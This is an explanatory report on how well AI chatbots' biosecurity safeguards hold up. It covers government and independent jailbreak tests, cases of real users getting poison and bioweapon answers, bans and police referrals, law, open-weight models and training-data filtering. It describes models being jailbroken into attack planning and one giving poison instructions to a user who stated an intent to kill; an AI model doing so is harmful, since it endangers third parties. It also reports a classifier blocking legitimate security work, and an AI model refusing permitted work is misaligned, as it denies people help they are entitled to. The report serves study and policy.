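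Conley and Chang also tested the models without the content filters and instructions that companies add to their finished products. Those filters provide much of the protection in biology, so the results in the May report are mainly evidence about refusal training and can't show how often an attacker would succeed against the whole system. The five-turn result in the Wall Street Journal does concern biological weapons, but "information about biological weapons" could mean anything from the history of a state programme to practical instructions. The result is worrying only to the extent that the answers were closer to practical instructions.

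### A government test with bombs and power grids

On 18 November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of a covert test. The test scenarios involved an explosive device and an attack on the power grid, so the results don't show how well biological safeguards work. They are still a useful comparison because the investigators used ordinary consumer chatbots without telling the companies, and tried to assemble a whole plan rather than get single answers.

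The investigators chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because they were widely used. They randomly assigned two to each scenario, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, all available in spring 2026. All four chatbots refused at first, but the investigators got past the refusals and had usable material from each in less than 12 hours.

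The GAO counted a plan as a success if it considered the plan largely viable after consulting experts and visiting sites. That standard is more demanding than getting a model to break its rules, but the GAO didn't test everything. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, one plan proposed a date when the expected event wasn't taking place, and others relied on inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. A careless attacker might have missed these errors, which the investigators found by checking the plans.

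Anthropic objected that the GAO had no comparison group working without AI, so it couldn't measure uplift. The GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope. It also accepted Anthropic's point that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the chatbots. Each chatbot was tested only once, and the tests used two different scenarios, so if one chatbot gave more help, the cause could have been weaker safeguards, an easier task or the investigator's luck. The GAO didn't disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

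WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* quotes a letter in which Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, though the company said it couldn't verify the GAO's findings. Google replied that the investigators had used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that the GAO's paid US accounts had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. That may help explain why the safeguards were lenient, but anyone willing to pay for a subscription could presumably get the same treatment.

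In its reply, OpenAI argued that the GAO hadn't consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators added themselves. The investigators did draw on outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI then reran the requests behind 325 responses on the newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. The GAO's report doesn't independently verify those results.

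FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that OpenAI also identified three responses it thought fell short of its policies, and that OpenAI said Astra refused the prompts behind them. If those three came from the 325, then more than 99% of the responses were acceptable by OpenAI's standards, yet the GAO still got a plan it considered viable. Both assessments could be right, because a plan can consist mostly of answers that would be harmless in another context, combined by someone who knows what they want.

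FedScoop also reports that one company, which the GAO didn't name, sorted more than 300 of the investigators' prompts by the type of reply they received. The company classed about a third of the replies as benign, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of the GAO acknowledged that this almost made the safeguards look good. But refusing or redirecting about two thirds of the prompts hadn't stopped the investigators from getting what they were after.

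The chatbots' safeguards included account suspensions, but IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat histories, and the GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safety measures or technical errors.

### Why the results can't go on one scale

GPT-5.6 Sol shows the problem well, because several testers examined the same model and reached very different results:

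| Tester | What the tester measured | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe responses to severe biology prompts, asked plainly | 0.943 out of 1 |
| OpenAI | Unsafe biology help withheld when attacked with stored jailbreaks | 5.8% |
| SecureBio | Refusals of biology requests that it thought the model should refuse | 66.2% |
| FAR.AI | Cost of finding a jailbreak that works on most requests in a domain | No jailbreak found; estimated cost above $14,000 |

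Sol looks almost unprotected in the second result and like one of the safest models available in the fourth, but the results don't contradict each other because the tests differed. OpenAI's stored jailbreaks partly targeted Sol's generation, and that test probably measured the model's training more than the filters around it. FAR.AI used a general set of attacks and looked for one that worked on more than three quarters of requests. SecureBio's requests included some that OpenAI may never have wanted Sol to refuse.

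The skill of the tester matters at least as much. The UK institute's seven hours were worked by people who break models for a living. A beginner might still fail after 700 hours, or might find a working jailbreak online in ten minutes. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, seven hours of expert time would cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's estimate for the best models. The institute tested different and older systems, so experts couldn't necessarily break the best models for $1,400, but the comparison shows why an automated search isn't necessarily the cheapest method.

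Models also change while researchers are writing up their results. The GAO tested in spring and published in November, and by then OpenAI had a new flagship model. Developers are right to point this out, although they can say it about almost any published test. Their claims of improvement would be much more convincing if the original testers could repeat their attacks on the new model and publish the results.

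Testers differ most in what they mean by "harmful". The UK institute counts answers that break the developer's policy, while the scientists in the Times report count answers they consider dangerous. The GAO wanted material that would work as part of a plan. An answer can break a policy but be wrong, be accurate but useless to someone without a laboratory, or help an attacker without breaking any policy. An attack success rate of 50% under one definition could therefore correspond to 5% or 90% under another, and the rates cannot be converted unless researchers grade the same answers under more than one definition.

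Comparisons within a single test are more reliable than comparisons between tests. FAR.AI's 240-fold gap between Grok and the two strongest models is meaningful because the researchers used the same attacks and the same standard on all four models. The institute's 40-fold increase is also informative, though it involves only two systems.

### Harder for whom?

Safeguards against biological misuse have become harder to defeat on the models whose developers have invested most in them. The institute's times, FAR.AI's results and the falling share of misses in SecureBio's test all support this. The improvement probably matters most against people who try a few known tricks and give up. Nothing in these tests suggests that any model's safeguards would stop a skilled professional with a free day.

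The difficulty has increased much less, if at all, for an attacker who can choose which model to use, because stronger safeguards on Claude do little to stop someone using Grok. In July 2026, FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5's safeguards in every domain it tried, with $58 worth of automated testing.

The effect on novices is not entirely clear, because they can use published jailbreaks instead of developing their own. The UK institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a comparable jailbreak, which is surely right. However, the ten-minute attack in its comparison used a weakness that was already public, and FAR.AI says some of the ingredients of its successful attacks take about fifteen minutes to find with a search engine. A model's protection against novices therefore depends largely on how quickly its developer notices and fixes published jailbreaks, and the time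 an expert takes to find a new one measures that speed only indirectly.

Novices also may not need a jailbreak. The institute found that models sometimes answered malicious requests directly, even in categories with safeguards. Developers at least partly allowed much of the type of dual-use information in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Experts might need 30 hours to jailbreak a model for weapon-specific instructions, but the same model might still answer a beginner's ordinary troubleshooting question within seconds.

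None of these tests repeated the 2025 study by giving a group of novices biology tasks on current models with all their safeguards running. The closest is the Times reporters' jailbreak of ChatGPT, in which people who weren't biologists used an already known method. But this was a single reported success, and the Times didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to judge how much the answer would have helped.

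## What happens after a model has answered a dangerous question?

Once a chatbot has given someone a dangerous answer, its developer can investigate the user, close the account and perhaps call the police, but can't take the answer back. The developer also has to discover these failures itself, because real users, unlike red-teamers, don't usually report the answers they get.

### The users the Wall Street Journal described

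The fullest public account of such users is a Wall Street Journal investigation published on 25 July 2026, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of people around the world asked it about poisons and biological weapons. Pearl (2026) notes in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that OpenAI told the newspaper most of the questions were about poisons. Headlines about hundreds of people seeking bioweapons therefore exaggerate the finding. Unlike infectious diseases, poisons can't spread from person to person.

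Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the conversations and judged some of them "deadly accurate", according to the Journal's unnamed sources. Herald Business reports that the experts also found some answers simple enough for someone with high-school biology to follow, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* attributes that judgement to OpenAI employees.

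Early in 2026, a user asked an AI how to make a banned poison, said it was for killing their parents, and got detailed instructions, according to the South Korean newspaper article *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절* (김, 2026). Because the user stated the intention outright, the safeguards' failure is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

OpenAI banned the accounts involved but did not tell US law enforcement. It said it refers cases to law enforcement when it finds a credible, real-world danger. OpenAI told the Journal that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release and can detect and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. It also said its safeguards had become "significantly stronger", Herald Business reports.

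According to The Decoder, the Journal also reported that employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, but that OpenAI still lowered the model's risk rating in autumn 2025. It isn't clear which rating was lowered. OpenAI still treats its newer GPT-5.6 family as High in biology, so it doesn't seem to have dropped that designation altogether.

### What the investigation leaves unclear

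The "hundreds" are people who asked, and published summaries of the investigation don't include how many of them ChatGPT answered or refused. Without those figures, nobody can calculate how often the safeguards failed. The period is also uncertain, since Pearl places the hundreds of users in one summer and The Decoder counts them from that summer onwards.

The number also depends on what OpenAI noticed, so the true number of people who sought such help could be considerably higher. A request for a poison by name would be easy to detect, but OpenAI might have missed someone who spread bland questions over several weeks.

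However, many of the people OpenAI did notice may have been harmless. A question about poison can come from a crime novelist, a worried parent or a teenager who wants to see whether the chatbot will answer. Pearl thinks the report strongly implies that these were real users rather than testers, but that doesn't show what they wanted. The summaries mention no attack resulting from the conversations, which is only partly reassuring because OpenAI closed the accounts and the police had no referral to follow up.

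Despite these gaps, the investigation provides evidence that the red-team tests couldn't, because the people in it were not paid to break the model. At least some of them got detailed answers that specialists considered accurate.

### From an automated flag to a ban

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes OpenAI's general process for handling violent users. Automated systems raise the first flag, as in the biology account reviews described earlier. These systems include classifiers and tools that compare material with lists of prohibited content.

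Trained staff then review the flagged account or conversation. They read the messages around the one that caused the flag and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can miss intent and nuance. They can dismiss the case, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass it on for a more detailed review.

If a user's offence warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

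Companies ban many accounts, mostly for reasons that probably have nothing to do with biology. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Biological cases are far rarer and take more work to judge. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic examined 30 days of activity and found about 35 separate research efforts that might be concerning, but couldn't be certain whether the people behind them meant any harm.

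### What a ban can achieve

A ban can stop the same account from getting more help. If the provider closes a novice's account after the third of many questions, the novice still has most of the work left to do.

The developer can also use records from the investigation behind the ban to find related accounts and improve its classifiers. Anthropic says it did this after the five cases of biological research described earlier (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*).

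Police can ask for records too. From July to December 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' data and disclosed data in 62 cases. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one. But police can only ask about a person they already suspect, so if OpenAI bans someone and tells nobody, the record is of little use to investigators who don't know about that person.

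The main weakness of a ban is that it can come too late. One of Anthropic's five cases was a bird flu researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*). Anthropic's classifiers had kept the researcher away from its most capable models, but the weaker ones still helped with study design, data analysis and writing. The researcher presumably kept that work after the ban.

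A banned user can also come back. In another of the five cases, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that might have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had provided access to Claude from a restricted region. Singh reports that the operator later regained access with new identities. A ban is therefore likely to work better against a novice who has one account and gives up easily than against an organised group.

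### When a company calls the police

OpenAI notifies law enforcement when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Before doing so, it investigates cases with signs of serious real-world harm more thoroughly, using structured criteria and sometimes advice from mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI says its criteria are flexible because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack.

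The word "imminent" fits a planned shooting better than a biological weapon. A person with a gun and a date in mind could act tomorrow, while someone trying to grow a pathogen might be months from success and might fail many times first. The danger could therefore be credible long before it was imminent. If OpenAI read its test strictly, it might see no reason to call the police until the attempt was nearly complete.

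The poison case is harder to reconcile with the policy. The user named the victims and the purpose, and poisoning a relative doesn't require months of laboratory work. The Decoder reports that OpenAI didn't report any of the incidents in the Journal's investigation, presumably including this one. OpenAI may have had evidence that the user was joking, but none is public.

OpenAI's staff had already argued about where to set the threshold. In the summer of 2025, employees from several departments met to discuss roughly ten cases, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises another Wall Street Journal report. The company was then referring about 15 to 30 cases a year. Its investigators wanted to refer many more, while its lawyers argued for more privacy.

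OpenAI employees wanted to alert the police about a user who described gun violence over several days, but the company's leaders decided against it. In February 2026 the same user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police, and the company says it would refer such an account today.

Referrals have since risen sharply. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. At that pace it would make more than 800 in a year, at least 27 times the old rate. El Destape's *OpenAI endurece los límites de ChatGPT* says these referrals were about imminent threats of violence. The total doesn't show whether any of them involved biology.

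### What OpenAI announced in October 2026

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced further changes (Moise, 2026, *OpenAI înăsprește regulile ChatGPT pentru adolescenți*). ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Users of all ages will get less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they obtained them (Engadget, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*).

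ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. The model may also become more cautious about apparently harmless questions when recent conversations contain signs of violence, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. OpenAI planned to introduce these changes over the following weeks.

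These measures seem designed mainly for shootings and similar attacks. Conversations end automatically only if they show signs of violence, but a careful person working towards a biological weapon might write only about cells and equipment. The measures would be more useful against someone like the user in the poison case.

OpenAI also plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months. The first edition will cover the second half of 2026 and include data and anonymised examples. OpenAI hasn't promised separate figures for biology, such as how many accounts it banned, how many of those users had already received a harmful answer, and how many cases went to the police. Those figures would resolve much of what the Journal's investigation left unclear.

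### What the law requires in late 2026

No US federal law requires AI companies to tell the police when a user asks about biological weapons, or to test their biological safeguards. Companies can refer a case voluntarily, and IBTimes UK reports that the decision largely depends on their own policies.

Congress was considering two bills in July 2026, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish article on the *Wall Street Journal* investigation. A House bill would give developers of advanced models seven days to report biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The second bill would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or stop AI systems that seriously threaten national security. Companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

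California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But in cases of misuse, that term covers catastrophic harm that has already happened, so a dangerous answer that hasn't yet hurt anyone would generally not count.

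From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Like the California law, it won't require them to report every suspicious user.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on testing. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to run and document adversarial tests, reduce the serious risks they find, and report serious incidents. A serious incident again means one that leads to actual harm, such as a death. The Act doesn't limit the share of dangerous biology questions that a model may answer.

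A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to a duty to report users. It requires services that host users' content to notify the authorities of any suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The EU adopted it just before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and its text doesn't specify whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

### Should companies have to report users?

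The public-safety case for mandatory reporting rests on information that only AI companies have. Anthropic expects AI providers to see threats that governments can't, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". If a company keeps such information to itself, police can't combine it with other evidence, such as a suspicious purchase or an earlier threat. Companies also have reasons to avoid referrals, which can be embarrassing and costly. After Tumbler Ridge, it is hard to argue that companies will always make the right decision on their own.

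The privacy objection is that most people who ask alarming questions are harmless, and a visit from the police can hurt them. OpenAI has argued that officers arriving unannounced may badly distress young people and their families. Mint describes a Texas teenager who spent hours acting out school shootings with ChatGPT. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police, and employees know of no violence by the teenager since. Some people will think OpenAI took a reckless risk and got lucky, while others will see the case as a reason not to treat every violent fantasy as a plan.

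A broad duty to report is unattractive because so few flags are likely to be correct. In the earlier example with invented figures, only about one in 500 was. If the law required a company to report every flag, most of the names the police received would belong to harmless people, many of them scientists. Human review would shorten the list, but a company facing penalties for missed cases would have good reason to report anyone it was unsure about. Researchers might then stop asking chatbots about pathogens, even for vaccine work.

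US law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find. A duty to report questions about toxins would be harder to apply. Such questions are usually legal, so a company would have to guess what the person asking intended, whereas child sexual abuse material is illegal whatever the sender intended.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this problem. It could apply when a user states an intention to kill or when human reviewers find a credible plan, even if the danger isn't imminent. The poison case would meet the first condition if the reviewers took the statement seriously. The duty probably wouldn't cover most of the scientists in Anthropic's cases, because the company couldn't say that they intended harm.

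Governments could also require companies to report safeguard failures without naming the user. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes requiring developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose incidents continually. A regulator that received such reports could learn how often a model gives dangerous answers and whether the developer fixed the cause. The privacy objection is much weaker here because the company doesn't have to share anyone's name. The reports wouldn't help the police find a particular attacker, but they would reveal failures before anyone was hurt, whereas most current laws apply only after deaths or injuries.

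## Does one model's refusal matter when other models and the open web remain?

A developer's safeguards cover only its own service, so a novice refused by one chatbot can ask another or search the web. The refusal still matters if those alternatives are much worse, which for a novice is usually true of the open web but often not of another chatbot.

### Asking somewhere else

Suppose a novice has a list of sensitive questions and can use three chatbots. The strictest refuses 95% of the questions, the next refuses 80% and the most lenient refuses 40%. These numbers are invented. If the three refuse for unrelated reasons, the share of questions that all of them refuse is

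0.95 × 0.80 × 0.40 ≈ 30%

and the novice gets an answer to the other 70%. If the stricter chatbots refuse everything the lenient one refuses, which is probably closer to the truth, the novice gets an answer to 60%.

Making the strictest chatbot stricter hardly changes the share of questions that all three refuse. If it refused 99% of the questions instead of 95%, that share would rise from 30% to 32%. Raising the most lenient chatbot's refusal rate from 40% to 80% would double the share to 61%.

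Real models differ even more than those in this example. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models on the benchmark described earlier. Of the prompts that SecureBio wants models to refuse, the model with the highest refusal rate refused almost all, and the one with the lowest refused fewer than 10%. Many of the models that refused least were old or small, so their answers may not have been very useful.

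The ranking also changes quickly. Over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rose by almost 30% after Google added a check to its programming interface, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more lenient. A novice who gets a refusal might get an answer from the same model a few months later, or the reverse.

Switching to another model after a refusal is the simplest way to use several models, but people can also combine them. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed that combining models can enable misuse even when each is safe on its own. In their tests, the stronger model never had to produce anything harmful, so a developer could enforce its rules perfectly and still contribute to the harm.

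Their most striking result came from a task that involved writing code with a deliberate security flaw. One pair of models succeeded 43% of the time, although neither managed more than about 3% alone. Pairing helped less when the weaker model was already fairly good at the task. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with the stronger model from the first pair.

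Jones and colleagues tested code, images and tweets, and they used another AI model to grade the code. They didn't test biology, where nobody can check an answer by running it. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had several models open at once, but the study can't show how much having several helped. The later tests by FAR.AI and Cisco measured one model at a time. The general finding is well supported, but the size of the effect in biology is unknown.

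### Who controls a downloaded model?

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides which safeguards it has. The developer's classifiers and bans don't come with the download, so only the refusal training is left.

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the organisation's research on AI and biotechnology, says her team found removing the safeguards from open-weight models "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thinks many capable actors could do it. Some novices probably couldn't, but they may only need to find a copy whose safeguards someone else has already removed.

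Developers also can't repair an open-weight model the way they repair a closed one. Every ChatGPT user gets the fix when OpenAI corrects a weakness, but if Z.ai, a Chinese developer, fixes one in its open-weight GLM series, older copies keep working and Z.ai can't see how people use them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could discover the five cases of worrying biological research partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

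Many people who use open-weight models don't run them on their own machines. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used data-centre chips to run Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and few novices have such chips. They would more likely use a website that hosts the model, and the host can add classifiers and ban accounts if it chooses to.

Open weights also have benefits. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit them, arguing that they make advanced AI more accessible and help defenders find and fix weaknesses. CBS News reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Claude's safeguards misclassified some of the company's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Open-weight models could similarly help a virologist whose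 questions trigger a classifier during an outbreak.

### How far behind are the open models?

The weak safeguards of open-weight models matter much more because these models are estimated to be months, not years, behind closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

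CAISI has found longer gaps, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its June release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

These estimates are for general ability, and the gap can vary by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a gap of six to seven months for hacking as of October 2026. Nobody seems to have published an equally careful figure for biology. But on two science tests that include biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI found GLM-5.2 scored within five points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was only two months older.

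GPT-5.2 belongs to a series that OpenAI has treated as High capability in biology since GPT-5. If GLM-5.2 is as good at biology as its overall results suggest, by June 2026 anyone could download a model that OpenAI would have released only behind several layers of safeguards. Its skill at biology is far from certain, because a model can do well on general tests and still be poor at virology.

### What the open models refuse

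Evaluators disagree about how often GLM-5.2 refuses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found the model a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks. The model refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Publicly available jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

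The wording of the tasks may explain the difference. In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten practical tasks that didn't state one. If it treats biology the same way, SaferAI's tasks may not have sounded malicious.

CAISI tested the American models with their public filters on and GLM-5.2 with no safeguards beyond its training. This fairly compares what users would encounter, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai's refusal training is worse than OpenAI's. The biology test also measured how detailed the models' answers were, not whether they were correct. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own.

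SecureBio's results suggest that GLM-5.2 isn't unusual, since even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the prompts it should have refused. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3, and other companies have released strong open-weight models too. There are few official results on how these models handle biology. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, covers only hacking.

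### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

The main proposed solution for open-weight models is to keep dangerous material out of their training data, because removing a model's refusals helps an attacker only if the model can then provide useful information.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models from scratch with and without such material. The researchers' filter searched the training documents for a list of technical terms. The strictest version removed every document that contained several of these terms, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked some of those documents, and the researchers kept the ones it approved. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

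The researchers measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test about dual-use biology that is harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so they removed items that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model couldn't compare the four answers. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

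The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best protections that developers can add after training. Those added protections also failed quickly when the researchers retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which someone might do without bad intentions, but the filtered models didn't regain the missing knowledge that way.

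This is much better than refusal training, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not many. Anyone equipped to start such retraining could continue at little extra cost. They think good training material would be harder to get, because the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and really dangerous material could be even harder to assemble. That difficulty would stop nearly any novice, but perhaps not a well-funded group.

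A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each. A filtered model with web search could therefore recover some of the information it lacks. One of the added protections stopped the models from using the supplied passages, so filtering and that protection work better together. No combination the researchers tried held up against retraining and supplied information at once.

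The effect of filtering on legitimate biology is less clear than the good general scores suggest. To check whether the models still knew harmless biology, the researchers used high-school and college questions and left out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlap too much with the filtered material. That was sensible for the experiment, but it means the results don't show how much a virologist would lose. The experiment also used models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the leading ones, and tested factual knowledge rather than troubleshooting.

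Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading answers might work better than refusals. *Deep Ignorance* tested a related idea, adding false biology to the training data, and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. In some cases, the false documents even raised the models' scores on dangerous topics, perhaps because they made biology in general more prominent in training. Giving a user a false answer differs from training a model on false data, but the result suggests that misinforming a model is harder than it sounds.

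### What has happened to filtering since 2025

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training the model against the unwanted subject while it learned everything else. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for that subject. Restoring a one-billion-parameter model to the level of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much retraining text as after filtering alone. This addresses the main weakness that O'Brien and colleagues identified, although the model was even smaller than theirs.

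It isn't clear whether the method will work on models hundreds of times larger, but one finding is encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is still far smaller than a leading chatbot.

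Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. The makers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. According to the same paper, other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by retraining it on viral genomes. This shows that retraining can weaken the protection, but the filter may still have helped, since nobody knows how well the model would have done without it.

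*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the hazardous sentences in the training data and marking them, so that the model learns which questions to refuse and loses less of its knowledge of harmless biology. This could suit a closed model but seems less promising for an open-weight one, because anyone who removes the refusals can still get the dangerous knowledge from the model.

*Position* (2026) warns that the same filtering methods also let a developer or government remove historical events or unwelcome opinions from a model. Developers therefore have a good reason to publish what they filter. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

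### Isn't it all on the web already?

A common objection to all these safeguards is that the information is public anyway. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes early sceptics who argued that a chatbot couldn't give an attacker anything a search engine didn't already offer.

One model's refusal makes little difference for individual facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Blocking the name of a disease or the history of a state weapons programme protects nobody, and developers mostly don't try. Refusal also makes little difference for some more worrying material. The Hindustan Times notes that advances in genetic sequencing have made recipes for biological agents widely available, and a trained virologist who knows what to look for can probably find most of this material without a chatbot.

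Evidence from Zhang and colleagues suggests that the open web can't replace AI for novices. Their participants who had the whole public web but no AI did far worse than those who had both.

A model does several things that a search engine doesn't, including selecting the relevant information. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting the information put together for you and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". A novice who searches finds hundreds of papers and has no good way to tell which ones matter. AI gave novices no advantage on Long-Form Virology, possibly because the researchers had already given everyone the right paper.

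Unlike a web page, a model can also restate a paper in simpler language and answer follow-up questions about a sentence the reader didn't understand.

Troubleshooting is probably the most important thing models add to the open web, because someone whose experiment has failed needs advice about that experiment, which may not be on any web page. The Hindustan Times reports that recent models scored between 55% and 61% on SecureBio's test of this skill without human help, on a par with teams of the best virologists.

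O'Brien and colleagues make a version of the public-information argument. They note that if a filtered model can find dangerous material by searching, a person could do the same search, so the model probably adds little. This holds when the page answers the question outright. Their test was like this because they wrote questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the passage. The test doesn't show how much a filtered model could help a novice with a paper they can find but not understand.

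The open web is also becoming harder to separate from AI. Google's search results include AI summaries, so a novice who gives up on a chatbot and goes back to searching may be using another model without thinking of it that way.

### When the most lenient model sets the level

SecureBio concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. This is true for a person who knows about such a model, can use it, and wants information that the model gets right. Claude's refusal delays that person only by the time it takes to open another website.

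Refusals can still matter for help that only the newest models can give. If open-weight models are four to eight months behind, strict safeguards on the best closed models keep that help from the public for about that long. The delay recurs with each new generation of models, as long as the gap lasts. Whether a few months matter depends on whether people use them to, for example, fix weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders.

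Many people also don't look for the most lenient model. Hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, although less restricted models were available. They probably used ChatGPT because they already had it. A refusal may well be enough to stop someone acting on impulse, even if a more determined person would go elsewhere.

Of the safeguards, monitoring depends least on what other companies do. If a novice tells ChatGPT what they are planning and then moves to an open-weight model, OpenAI still has the first conversation and can report it. This works only if the novice tries a monitored service first and the company acts on what it finds. OpenAI did not act in the cases the Wall Street Journal described.

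## How much does the information that gets through help a novice?

In the only large trial to put novices in a real laboratory, access to AI models from mid-2025 did not raise the share who finished the whole job, though it probably helped a little with parts of it. Researchers disagree about whether the novices failed because they lacked practical skill or because the models gave them wrong advice.

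### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial from June to August 2025. By then, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. But it was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to carry out experiments successfully. The only hands-on studies had been short or very small. One was *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work.

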